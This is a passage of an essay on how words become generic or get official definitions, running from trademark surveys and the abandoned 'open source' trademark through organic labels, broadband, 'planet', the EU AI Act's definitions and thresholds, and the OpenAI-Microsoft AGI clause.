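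Under the primary significance test, a word is generic if its main meaning to the relevant public is a kind of product, and a trademark if its main meaning is the product's source. Many words have both meanings. American Thermos argued that it should keep its rights as long as some buyers still knew the name as a brand, but the courts relied on what most buyers understood it to mean.

Congress wrote the test for whether a brand name has become generic into the trademark statute after an appeals court ruled "Monopoly" generic, based on a survey about why people bought the board game. Someone may want Monopoly because it is fun, without caring who makes it, and still know that it is a brand. The statute therefore excludes "purchaser motivation" from the test. At the U.S. Senate hearing published as *The Trademark Clarification Act of 1983* (1984), the ruling's critics complained that it had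 upset sixty years of settled law.

The judges in the thermos case took account of the minority who still recognised the brand by restricting how Aladdin could use the word. Aladdin had to write it in small letters and after "Aladdin's", and could never call its bottles "genuine" or "original". The brand's owner kept "Thermos" with a capital T. In the same dispute between the two firms in Canada, the Exchequer Court of Canada (1969) agreed that the word had become generic but left the trademarks valid, because a substantial portion of consumers still connected them with the owner's bottles. The two courts largely agreed about what the public understood but reached different legal results.

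### Two survey designs

A standard survey method is named after the survey Aladdin used in the thermos case. Interviewers asked 3,300 people whether they knew the type of container that keeps soup or coffee hot or cold, then what type of store they would go to for one and what they would ask the clerk for. Later questions covered other words for the container, what people called the ones they had at home and, last, any brand names they knew. About 75 percent of adults familiar with the containers called them a "thermos", and 11 percent used "vacuum bottle". Only about 12 percent of adults knew that "thermos" was a trademark.

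The company's survey asked 3,650 people to name any trademarks or brand names they knew for such containers, and about a third answered "Thermos". The trial judge gave this less weight because the question gave people almost no chance to show that they used the word generically. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who asks a clerk for "a kleenex" may also know that Kleenex is one company's brand, as Heymann points out. A Thermos survey can miss this overlap.

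The second survey design comes from a case that DuPont, the maker of Teflon, brought against the manufacturer Yoshida over a zipper called "Eflon". Yoshida replied that "Teflon" had become generic. In its survey, 86 percent of women who had heard of non-stick pans gave "Teflon" as the only name for them. DuPont's telephone interviewers first explained that "Chevrolet" is a brand name and "automobile" a common name, then asked people to classify eight words.

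| Word | Brand name (%) | Common name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| STP | 90 | 5 |
| Coke | 76 | 24 |
| Jello | 75 | 25 |
| Teflon | 68 | 31 |
| Thermos | 51 | 46 |
| Aspirin | 13 | 86 |
| Margarine | 9 | 91 |
| Refrigerator | 6 | 94 |

The judge ruled for DuPont in 1975. He thought Yoshida's survey questions left it unclear whether people had offered "Teflon" as a brand or as the name of a kind of coating, whereas DuPont's addressed that distinction directly. Courts have generally preferred DuPont's survey design since then.

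About a decade after the courts declared "Thermos" generic, half the public classed it as a brand, although Aladdin's survey had found that only 12 percent knew it was one. The company's later efforts may have changed some minds, but the way the question was asked probably explains most of the gap. People who have seen "Thermos" on a label can recognise it as a brand when an interviewer has just taught them to look for one, even if they never think of it as one in a shop.

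### The Booking.com survey

The travel company Booking.com used a Teflon survey when the US Patent and Trademark Office refused to register its name. The office thought consumers would take "Booking.com" to mean any online booking service. The company's expert taught respondents that Toyota, Chase and Staples.com were brands and that "automobile", "bank" and "officesupplies.com" were common names. After a test question about Kellogg and cereal, respondents classified seven terms, each with a description of the product. Of the respondents, 74.8 percent classified Booking.com as a brand.

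The expert had included "washingmachine.com" in the survey to find out how many people would call anything ending in ".com" a brand, and 33 percent did. Subtracting that from the share who called Booking.com a brand leaves about 42 points, which is a better measure of what people knew about Booking.com. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. The Patent and Trademark Office had not challenged the lower court's reading of the evidence, and consumers don't call Travelocity, a competitor, "a Booking.com".

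Heymann found several faults in the survey. The expert described washingmachine.com as a site for reviews and sales of washing machines, but the address only redirects to Wayfair, a home goods store. Hardly any respondents can have come across it, yet only 6.3 percent chose "don't know", so nearly everyone was guessing. Heymann suspects the Teflon design may measure whether respondents are good students rather than what they understand when they shop. The Thermos design is closer to an actual purchase, but it mainly records which word people use.

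### Dictionaries and collections of text

Surveys are expensive and can't show how the public understood a word in 1950, so courts have often turned to dictionaries and newspapers instead. Hoopes (2019), in *Reclaiming the Primary Significance Test*, calls this a mistake, because such sources can show at most how the majority uses a word, while the law depends on what the word primarily signifies to the public. For example, people who "google" things on other search engines still know that Google is a company. In 2017 a US appeals court declined to rule "Google" generic even though people use it as a verb.

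Dictionaries also aren't independent of trademark owners. In 1940 the president of American Thermos planned to have lawyers draft a definition of "thermos" and persuade dictionaries to print it, since he could not keep the word out. A Dutch court ruled "Teflon" generic largely because it appeared in the dictionary. According to Osborne Clarke's *Could the owners of the “Teflon” brand escape the dreaded “generic” curse*, an appeal court reversed that ruling in 2001, after hearing evidence that the owner had actively policed the name.

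Heilpern, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Going Generic*, propose corpus linguistics, the study of large searchable collections of real text, to supplement or replace these tools. They used it to trace how "escalator" and "trampoline" stopped being brand names, which they treat as ordinary, usually slow, linguistic drift. An advantage of these texts is that nobody wrote them for a lawsuit. But both words had already lost protection, so the two studies cannot show whether the method would also classify a still-protected brand as generic. A harder test would include "Google" or "Xerox", which people use loosely but still recognise as brands.

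Hoopes's objection applies to corpora too. Capital letters are an unreliable way to separate brand from common noun, because Heymann notes that Microsoft Word capitalises "kleenex" automatically and that Google's search ignores capitals. Online text also overrepresents some people, since 76 percent of the US users of Yelp, a review site, have attended college. Counting how journalists use "open source" would have the same weakness, because it would not show what their readers conclude about a model.

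### Whether owners can slow the process

Neves de Carvalho and colleagues, reporting on a survey of 84 jurisdictions, found that owners of famous marks commonly watch the market, object to misuse, run public awareness campaigns and issue rules for using the name. Owners also try to keep the mark an adjective, as in "Velcro fasteners", and to give the public another name for the product. The maker of Con-Tact, an adhesive plastic sheeting, always put a descriptive phrase next to its trademark. In *Stix Products, Inc. v. United Merchants & Mfrs., Inc* (1968), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York took this as an attempt to avoid what had happened to Thermos. In 2017 Velcro released a comic video called "Don't Say Velcro". There is clear evidence that owners do these things, but much less that the public listens.

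American Thermos is the best-documented case of a company failing to stop its brand name from becoming a common word. It sent 178 letters of protest in 1957 and 1,171 in 1961, and it put its name on tents and camp stoves so that the word would stop meaning a bottle. The trial judge concluded that these efforts came too late. DuPont had put words like "coating" next to "Teflon" from the start and kept its trademark, which suggests that early effort works better, but two companies are too few to prove it. Most women in Yoshida's survey still called the coating "Teflon", so DuPont may have taught people that the word was a brand without changing how they talked.

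Kemp Malone, a philologist who testified in the thermos case, thought that people adopt the shortest and simplest word that will do. If he was right, letters asking editors not to use "thermos" as a common noun will not achieve much when the alternative is "vacuum-insulated container".

In Britain and the European Union, a court can revoke a mark that has become the common name in the trade only if the owner's acts or inactivity caused it. An owner's efforts to prevent generic use therefore count in law even if they fail. Dryrobe, which makes outdoor changing robes, sued a rival called D-Robe and won in 2025. *When your brand becomes the word* (2026), by Lewis Silkin, the law firm that represented D-Robe, explains that since about 2019 Dryrobe had used web-crawling software to find misuse, asked journalists to write "changing robe" and searched social media for people to correct. The judge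 accepted that some of the public used the word generically by November 2024 but found that it still indicated one maker, and praised the company's "relentless efforts". The owner of "Grillz", a name for decorative tooth covers, showed no such efforts and lost that part of its registration in 2018.

These cases show that trying to stop generic use of a brand name helps its owner win where the law rewards that effort, but they don't show that Dryrobe changed how swimmers talk. Testing that would take surveys before and after a campaign, preferably compared with surveys on a similar brand that ran no campaign.

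### The abandoned trademark on "open source"

Brand owners try to keep a name from becoming an ordinary phrase, but in 1998 the promoters of "open source" tried to gain legal control of a phrase made of ordinary words. Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, applied to register it while president of Software in the Public Interest, the non-profit behind Debian. According to Tech Monitor's *open source initiative gives up on trademark*, Perens paid the fee personally, then left and assigned the mark to Eric Raymond, with whom he founded the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Software in the Public Interest claimed that it still owned the mark. OSI's November 1998 announcement, *OSI Launch*, nevertheless put owning and defending the mark first in its mission.

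By June 1999 the application to register "open source" as a trademark had lapsed. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source Certification* (1999), Raymond said there was "virtually no chance" of registration because the phrase was too descriptive. He added that this was partly a result of OSI's success in making the idea popular. Leibovitch (1999) reported in *Keeping Kosher* that Perens disagreed and called for a new application.

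Trademark law ranks names by how far they are from describing the product, as the lawyer Mitchell explains in *“Open Source” Is Nobody’s Property*. Invented words such as "Kodak" are easiest to protect, followed by ordinary words unrelated to the product, such as "Apple" for computers, and then words that hint at a quality, such as "Greyhound" for buses. Descriptive names come last and are protected only if long use has taught the public that they point to one supplier. "Open source" plainly describes software whose source is open, and it had no such history.

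Computer companies had also worn out the word "open" before 1998. Mitchell quotes someone at a 1991 conference who had worked out that, to any supplier, "open" meant its own products and "proprietary" meant everybody else's. (Mitchell, who calls licences open source without OSI's approval, admits to having an interest in the matter.)

In December 2025 David Heinemeier Hansson, whose company 37signals had called a product open source in defiance of OSI's definition, claimed that the phrase was widely used before OSI tried to control it. Whitacre (2025), in *Something Big Happened in 1998*, checked about 53 million posts in the computing sections of Usenet, an early online forum. The phrase "open source" appeared in only 0.004 percent of posts from before OSI existed, compared with 0.686 percent of later ones. This contradicts Hansson's claim, but it doesn't show that the trademark application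 should have succeeded, because a phrase can be descriptive from its first use.

### What a certification mark could have done

Perens had applied for a certification mark, which suited the purpose better than an ordinary trademark. The owner of a certification mark sets a standard and lets others use the mark on goods that meet it, instead of using it to identify its own products. The French community that owns the certification mark "Roquefort" won a case in 1962 against a New York cheese importer. If Perens's registration had succeeded, OSI could have sued a company that sold software as "Open Source" under a licence that failed the definition. Buyers could then have relied on the phrase without reading the licence.

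A trademark on "open source" would have had limits. American law lets competitors use a protected term in its descriptive sense, a safeguard the Supreme Court cited in the Booking.com case, so a company might still have written that its program's source was open. Journalists and forum users could have gone on using the phrase loosely. If enough people had done so, the mark could have become generic, and OSI would have had far less money than a bottle manufacturer to police the press and prevent it. The mark also wouldn't have settled what "open source" should require of an AI model. It would only have strengthened OSI's claim to decide, and it isn't clear that a registration for software would have covered model weights.

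OSI instead announced a different mark, "OSI Certified", for software under approved licences, and asked people not to buy software that misused the phrase. Mitchell later found that OSI held four registrations, covering "Open Source Initiative" and "Open Source Initiative Approved License". OSI can use its marks against a company that falsely claims its approval, but not against one that merely calls a restricted model open source, because it had to disclaim any exclusive right to the words "open source".

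### How far the comparison with AI terms goes

In the thermos case, dealers treated the word as a brand throughout, but most shoppers did not. The judges held that careful usage within a trade does not decide what a word means to everyone else. Programmers who agree that an "agent" is a model running tools in a loop are in the dealers' position. Malone's point about short words may also apply. The public never adopted "vacuum bottle", but "open weight" may be easier to adopt because it is as short as "open source".

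A brand owner loses when its word broadens, so it has a reason to send a thousand letters a year objecting to misuse. AI companies, by contrast, gain when AI terms broaden. The Open Source Initiative comes closest to owning "open source", and nobody owns "agent" or "reasoning".

Buyers also lose something different when a technical term broadens than when a brand name becomes generic. A shopper who asked for a thermos and got one made by Aladdin still had a bottle that kept coffee hot, because the word still identified the kind of product even though it no longer identified the maker. When "open source" broadens, a customer may get a model whose licence forbids what they planned to do with it. The judges in the thermos case allowed generic use because it enriched the language and prevented a monopoly on the word, but neither reason justifies a vendor calling a scripted chatbot an agent.

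American law protects AI terms in one respect. Once a word has been generic for a product, no company can make it a trademark for that product, even if the public comes to see it as a brand. Linford (2015), in *A Linguistic Justification for Protecting "Generic" Trademarks*, criticises this rule because words often narrow in meaning. "Hound", for example, once meant any dog. Microsoft had evidence that 67 percent of relevant consumers saw "Windows" as a single company's brand, but the judge would not let a jury consider the change, because programmers had used "windows" for a type of screen display before Microsoft adopted the name. Microsoft then bought the name "Lindows" from its rival for $20 million.

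Linford would apply the primary significance test in both directions, so a common word could become a trademark if most people came to associate it with one company's product. For AI terms, the existing rule seems safer. Under that rule, a company couldn't stop competitors from using the word "agent", even if it had advertised until most people thought only of its own product when they heard the word.

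### A survey on "open source AI"

Mitchell complains that OSI has not answered repeated calls for an independent survey of what developers understand by "open source", and suspects that it fears the result. American judges sometimes reason the same way. *Genericness Surveys in Trademark Disputes* cites a 1985 ruling that when a trademark owner could have afforded a survey but did not run one, a court may infer that the answers would have been unfavourable. The inference is weaker for a non-profit than for a large company, and anyone else could also run the survey.

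Nobody thinks "open source AI" is a brand name, so the survey would have to ask what the label promises. It could recruit two groups, developers who build on AI models and managers who approve purchases, and proceed as follows:

1. Before giving any lesson, ask an open question in the Thermos style, such as what people would ask a supplier for if they wanted a model to run and modify on their own computers.
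2. Explain that a label can promise one thing and not another. "Decaffeinated" coffee contains little caffeine, but it need not be organic.
3. Check that people have understood, using another everyday label.
4. Show them "open source AI model" and a list of statements in random order. For each, they choose "the label promises this", "it does not", "I don't know" or "I have never heard this label".

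| Statement | What agreement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | Little, since nearly every definition includes it |
| Any company may sell access to it | People expect a licence without commercial limits |
| The developer has published the training code | People expect more than open weights |
| Outsiders can download all the training data | People expect more than OSI's own definition requires |
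| It answers more accurately than other models | Nothing, since no definition includes it |

The last statement is a control, as washingmachine.com was in the Booking.com survey. Suppose 60 percent thought the label guaranteed training code and 25 percent thought it guaranteed accuracy. The best estimate of real understanding would then be 35 percent, because about a quarter of people seem to credit the label with anything good. The "never heard" option would remove some of the guessing that Heymann found in the Booking.com survey, and the opening question would show whether people use the phrase unprompted.

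The results could count against either side. If most managers expected to be able to download the training data, OSI's definition would be looser than public understanding, as Schneier and Kühn might have predicted. If most developers expected only a downloadable file, OSI would be much like American Thermos in 1957, trying to teach people a meaning they had already dropped. A split between the two groups is at least as likely. The thermos judges' rule for a split was to follow the general public. But they were deciding who could use a word, and someone writing a definition for engineers could reasonably follow the engineers.

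## When official definitions hold, are gamed or go out of date

An official definition helps buyers only if sellers stop using the word for products that don't meet it. A company that cares only about money will weigh the revenue it gets from using the word against the likely cost of misusing it.

### A model of false labelling

Suppose a label brings a company an extra €100,000 a year, but its product does not meet the criteria. Inspectors have a 5 percent chance of catching the company, which would cost it €1 million in fines, refunds and lost business. The expected penalty is 0.05 × €1 million, or €50,000, so false labelling is profitable. It would stop being profitable if the chance of being caught rose above 10 percent or the penalty rose above €2 million. In general, a seller who fails the criteria gains from using the label when *b* > *p* × *F*, where *b* is the benefit, *p* the chance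 of being caught and *F* the penalty.

Buyers care about what share of the labelled products deserve the label. That depends on how many sellers qualify and how often the others cheat. In each row below, there are 100 sellers. All who qualify use the label, and one in five of the rest uses it falsely.

| Sellers who qualify | Sellers who use the label falsely | Labelled products that qualify |
|---|---|---|
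| 90 | 2 | 98% |
| 60 | 8 | 88% |
| 10 | 18 | 36% |

If all 100 sellers used the label, buyers would learn nothing from it, because choosing a labelled product would be the same as choosing at random.

Buyers may notice the fakes and pay less. Suppose the €100,000 premium shrinks in proportion to the share of labelled products that qualify. In the bottom row it falls to about €36,000, less than the expected penalty, so some fakers give up. When only ten are left, half the labelled products qualify and the premium is €50,000, equal to the expected penalty. An honest seller who spends €40,000 a year to meet the criteria still gains €10,000 from the label. But if inspectors caught only 3 percent of fakers, false labelling would be profitable until the premium fell to €30,000. Honest sellers would then lose money and drop out, and buyers would have no reason to pay for the label. The economist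 George Akerlof described a similar collapse in the market for used cars in 1970. In this model, a label survives only if the expected penalty for faking it is higher than the cost of earning it.

The model probably overstates cheating, since many sellers are honest even when it costs them. It also assumes that inspectors can tell who fails. If the criteria are vague, nobody can prove a violation and *p* is close to zero, which is one reason agent washing carries so little risk. A seller may also meet the letter of a definition without having the quality it was meant to mark, and then runs no risk however large the fine.

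### Organic and natural food

Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act in 1990 to replace a mixture of state and private standards with a national one. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published its first draft in 1997. The draft did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge used as fertiliser. More than 275,000 people and organisations sent comments, most of them hostile. The department excluded all three from the final rules, which took full effect in October 2002.

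The USDA's rules for organic food set specific requirements that inspectors can check. Farmers must not have applied prohibited substances, which include most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers, to the land for three years before the harvest. A food labelled "organic" must consist of at least 95 percent organic ingredients, not counting water and salt. Certifiers accredited by the USDA inspect each farm and its records every year. The farms pay these certifiers, which gives them some reason to be lenient. The civil fine for a false claim is only about $20,000 per violation.

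Between 2010 and 2017 a Missouri farmer, Randy Constant, sold more than $142 million of grain, most of it falsely labelled as organic. Buyers fed much of it to livestock whose meat was also sold as organic. A federal judge sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison in 2019. Despite the risk of such a severe penalty, the fraud lasted seven years because organic maize looks exactly like other maize and sells for far more. The USDA responded with rules to catch more fraud. Since March 2024 it has required most brokers and importers to be certified too, and certifiers must make some inspections without warning.

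Organic rules say that hens must have access to the outdoors. Some egg producers met this requirement legally by building roofed porches with solid floors and counting those as outdoors. The USDA issued a rule against this in January 2017, withdrew it in 2018 under a new administration and issued another in 2023. In the meantime, shoppers who paid extra for eggs from hens on grass had no claim against these producers, because the eggs met the official definition of "organic".

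"Natural" has much weaker rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most food labels, has an informal policy from the early 1990s of objecting to the word if a food contains something artificial or synthetic that a buyer would not normally expect. The USDA has a separate policy for meat, which requires minimal processing and no artificial ingredients but does not cover how the animal lived. In 2015 the FDA asked the public whether it should define the word and received thousands of comments, but it did not adopt a definition in the years after. Some enforcement has come from private lawsuits. In 2013 PepsiCo agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit over the words "all natural" on its Naked juices, and said it would stop using them.

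Surveys by the testing organisation Consumer Reports in the mid-2010s found that more shoppers looked for "natural" than for "organic". Most thought that "natural" ruled out pesticides and genetically modified ingredients, and almost half thought an independent party had verified the claim. This gives sellers who could earn the organic label a reason to use "natural" instead, since it is cheaper to use even though it guarantees less.

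Buyers still read meanings into the organic label that the official standard doesn't include. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 55 percent of American adults said that organic fruit and vegetables were healthier than conventional ones, although the USDA's rules cover how farmers grow food, not its health benefits. The survey took place long after the standard took effect in 2002, so it can't show how much the standard changed people's beliefs. It does suggest that the standard is much better at controlling sellers than at informing shoppers.

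### Broadband

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, uses its definition of "broadband" to measure progress, and the definition does not restrict what companies may advertise. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to report on whether "advanced telecommunications capability" is reaching all Americans in a "reasonable and timely fashion". The Act describes this capability as "high-speed" and "high-quality" but sets no minimum speed.

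In its first report, in 1999, the FCC chose a speed of more than 200 kilobits per second (kbps) in both directions. That was about four times as fast as an ordinary telephone line, and enough to change web pages as quickly as a reader turns the pages of a book. The FCC predicted that the concept would evolve, and that a later report might express the minimum in megabits per second (1 Mbps is 1,000 kbps).

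The FCC took eleven years to act on its own prediction. In its fourth report, in 2004, it still used 200 kbps and concluded that deployment was reasonable and timely. In September 2008 the FCC's consumer web page, *Broadband*, still gave the same figure. By then people were sharing photographs and video, and a five-megabyte photograph takes 200 seconds to arrive at 200 kbps. The agency raised the minimum in 2010 to 4 Mbps for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads (4/1), and described the change as "overdue", according to TechNewsWorld's *FCC Raises the Broadband Bar*. It moved to 25/3 in 2015 and to 100/20 in 2024. It considered increases in 2016 and 2021 but decided against them.

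The FCC's *2024 Section 706 Report* bases the latest increase on the speeds that providers offer, common applications need and customers buy when they have a choice. It also notes that Congress had treated places with less than 100/20 Mbps as inadequately served when it funded new networks. This is a sensible way to revise a number, because it goes back to what the number was for. But no rule requires the FCC to do this at any particular time.

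The choice of benchmark matters because a negative finding obliges the FCC to take immediate action to speed up deployment. In 2024 about 7 percent of Americans, and 28 percent of people in rural areas, could not get 100/20 service from a network on the ground. The FCC concluded that deployment was not reasonable and timely, with two of the five commissioners dissenting. In August 2026 it reached the opposite conclusion, reporting that 96.9 percent of Americans had access at the same speed (FCC, 2026).

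Coverage had improved, but the FCC had also changed the test. The 2024 report took universal availability as its goal and considered whether people could afford broadband and whether they subscribed. In 2025 the FCC proposed judging availability alone, which it said followed the plain language of the law. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) notes that the new report doesn't analyze affordability or adoption. About 3 percent of Americans still lacked the service, so the 2024 test might well have produced another negative finding. Keeping the same numerical definition therefore doesn't guarantee the same finding, because officials can change what they assess with it.

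The word "access" is also flexible. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) called it misleading to say that 99.7 percent of the population had access to 100/20 Mbps service by satellite. Fewer than half of satellite users got those speeds in 2025, and trees or buildings can block the signal. Gomez agreed with the overall result but objected to parts of the analysis. She also criticised the majority for abolishing a long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps that the FCC had set only two years earlier.

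Most people probably never learned any of these numbers. The FCC itself accepts that "broadband" in general use covers more than the capability the law describes. The US Census Bureau asks households whether they have "broadband (high speed) Internet service such as cable, fiber optic, or DSL", without mentioning a speed, so a family with a slow DSL line can truthfully answer yes. The FCC (2026) still uses the old 200 kbps threshold in its statistics for December 2024, but calls services that meet it "Internet access" instead of broadband. This lets researchers compare the figures with those from earlier years.

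### Planet

Nobody stood to make much money from the definition of "planet". Astronomers needed a definition because in 2005 a team announced the discovery of Eris, an icy body beyond Neptune that seemed to be larger than Pluto. If Pluto was a planet, there was a good case for calling Eris one too. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), which approves official names for objects in space, used different committees to name planets and smaller bodies, so it had to decide which committee should name Eris.

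An early proposal for defining a planet relied mainly on roundness and would have given the solar system twelve planets at first, and more later. In August 2006, in Prague, 424 of the International Astronomical Union's roughly 10,000 members voted on a stricter version. It requires a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood" around its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition because it travels among many other icy bodies.

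This definition is not very precise. Thousands of asteroids share Jupiter's orbit, and it doesn't specify how clear an orbit must be. In 2015 the astronomer Jean-Luc Margot proposed a test based on the masses of the body and its star and the size of the body's orbit, which all eight planets pass easily. The definition also covers only bodies that orbit the Sun, although astronomers have confirmed more than 6,000 around other stars and call them planets too.

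Even so, textbooks and museums quickly changed to eight planets, probably because teachers and publishers want to give the same answer as everybody else. In the labelling model, *b* is close to zero for anyone tempted to misuse the word. People who disagree with the definition do so openly. Arizona, where Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto, made it the official state planet in 2024. Some planetary scientists also still call Pluto a planet, because they care more about its geology than its orbit. Philip Metzger and colleagues searched two centuries of research and found that astronomers had almost never used orbit-clearing to decide what counted as a planet. The IAU's ruling has therefore been more successful at settling what children learn than how specialists speak.

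### The EU's definition of an AI system

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it defined artificial intelligence by a list of techniques. Software counted if its developers had used at least one technique from an annex and it produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex covered machine learning, systems based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical, search and optimisation methods. Under the proposal, the Commission could update the list without a new law.

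An engineer could check a product against such a list fairly easily. But because the list included statistical methods, it would have covered a spreadsheet that forecast a supermarket's milk sales, while a new technique would have fallen outside it until the Commission added it. In 2022 the member states' governments dropped the statistical group. In 2023 the European Parliament moved towards the OECD's definition. The OECD revised that definition in November 2023, and the final Act follows the revised wording closely. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions.

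The new version should age better because it doesn't depend on which techniques are fashionable. Other governments use similar wording, so a company can often apply one analysis in several countries. But much now depends on the meaning of "infers". The Commission's guidelines, issued in February 2025, a few days after the definition began to apply, exclude a chess program that searches through moves using hand-written rules and a program that forecasts a price by averaging past prices.

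The guidelines are less clear about older statistical methods. They appear to exclude some uses of logistic regression, which banks have used for decades to estimate how likely a borrower is to default. But the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. A bank may therefore be unsure whether such a model counts as an AI system, and a bank choosing between an old method and a newer one might prefer the old one partly to stay outside the law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so enforcement cannot yet show where the boundary lies.

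Companies have an incentive to tell investors that a product is AI and to tell regulators that it is ordinary statistics. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence of AI in 40 percent of them, though in some of these cases analysts and websites had applied the label, not the start-ups themselves. It also found that start-ups with the label tended to raise more money. The "organic" label creates no such conflict, because a farm gains nothing from proving that its produce is not organic.

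The Act's wording has probably not changed what the public means by AI, since few people are likely to read the definition. Pew reported in 2023 that only 30 percent of American adults recognised all six everyday uses of AI described in its questions. No comparable European survey from before and after the Act is widely cited.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The supplier must notify the Commission within two weeks, test for and reduce serious risks, and report major incidents. The threshold is not final, because the supplier may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that has similar capabilities or reach.

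When negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, outside estimates put very few models above it, among them OpenAI's GPT-4. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI counted more than 30. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V3, the base for its R1 reasoning model, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the threshold. R1 still rivalled some of the best models of early 2025.

The threshold goes out of date because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computation. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later. A lower threshold would catch such a model, but it would also catch many older and weaker ones. The training total also leaves out the computation that reasoning models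 use while answering, which accounts for part of their performance.

Developers could also game the threshold. The Commission allows estimates a 30 percent margin, so a developer could report a model that took 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 0.98 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because they usually have to estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of training, if the developer reveals either. There is no public evidence that a developer has done this. It would probably not help the most prominent companies avoid scrutiny, because the Commission can designate their models even below the threshold.

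Unlike the FCC's benchmark, the threshold must by law be adjusted as technology changes. But the law sets no deadline for this, and a delay could leave a developer just above the threshold with years of extra duties.

### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match or surpass people at most intellectual tasks, helped determine who would profit from OpenAI's technology. In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment by Microsoft. OpenAI, then controlled by a non-profit, agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI" technology, so that Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover AGI itself. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects public descriptions of the arrangement over the years.

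The contract became public only in 2026, as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording nearly matches OpenAI's 2018 charter, where it works well as a statement of ambition, but it is too vague for a contract. A system might beat people at all desk work but be unable to lift a patient or repair a roof. Whether it outperforms them at "most" valuable work would then depend on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that a system might have to be in wide use before anyone could measure this, and that law or ethics might keep it out of some jobs.

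A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold to the test. According to documents that the technology publication The Information described in December 2024, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* presents this as an addition to the earlier wording, not a replacement. Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor proxy for intelligence. A mediocre product with a billion subscribers might pass, while a system that cured diseases for free would not. The test was also not fully measurable, because judging a system's "ability" to generate profit partly requires a forecast. The threshold suited Microsoft, since OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

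By mid-2025 the definition had become a source of conflict. Slashdot's *What is AGI?*, summarising press reports, says that OpenAI's executives believed they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed self-declared milestones of this kind as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. Yet Reuters reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue and that these payments would essentially end with AGI, so a successful declaration would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue.

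In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement named no panel members and gave no test for them to apply. The companies also made less of the agreement depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI, and would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The revenue payments still depended on the panel's decision. Late that year Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI", but Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement in February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

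OpenAI and Microsoft abandoned the idea two months later. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both concluded that the clause no longer applied, and the phrase about technology progress is hard to read any other way.

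Other industries had already learned to avoid this kind of clause. Reuters compares it with catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster happens. After a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane, the industry moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a given place. Companies that buy experimental drugs often promise extra payments if the FDA approves the drug by a set date. OpenAI and Microsoft now similarly use dates and a cap. AGI may still be a condition in other contracts, though. GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* describes a hidden milestone that could oblige Amazon to invest a further $35 billion, and reporters have speculated that the milestone is AGI.

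The public could not have learned what AGI meant from these agreements. OpenAI used the word in its charter and announcements, but the profit test that changed its meaning was in documents meant for investors. People who heard the company announce AGI under the 2023 terms would have assumed it had built a machine as capable as a person, not one that could earn a certain sum.

### Conditions for a definition to last

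| Definition | Who writes it | What depends on it | Who checks | How it changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | Congress and the USDA | Higher prices | Certifiers paid by farms | New rules after public comment | Held, with some serious fraud |
| Natural | Informal agency policies | Higher sales | Mostly private lawsuits | Rarely | Sellers use it freely |
| Broadband | FCC | Duty to act, political credit | FCC, from providers' data | When the FCC chooses | Out of date for years at a time |
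| Planet | IAU | Names and textbooks | Any astronomer | A vote of members | Held in schools, disputed by some scientists |
| AI system | EU lawmakers | Legal duties and fines | Companies first, then regulators | New law or guidelines | Redrafted before use, unclear at the edges |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU lawmakers | Extra safety duties | Mostly the developer's own figures | Commission decision | Catches more models, misses some strong ones |
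| AGI | The two companies | Billions of dollars | OpenAI, later an expert panel | Renegotiation | Removed before anyone applied it |

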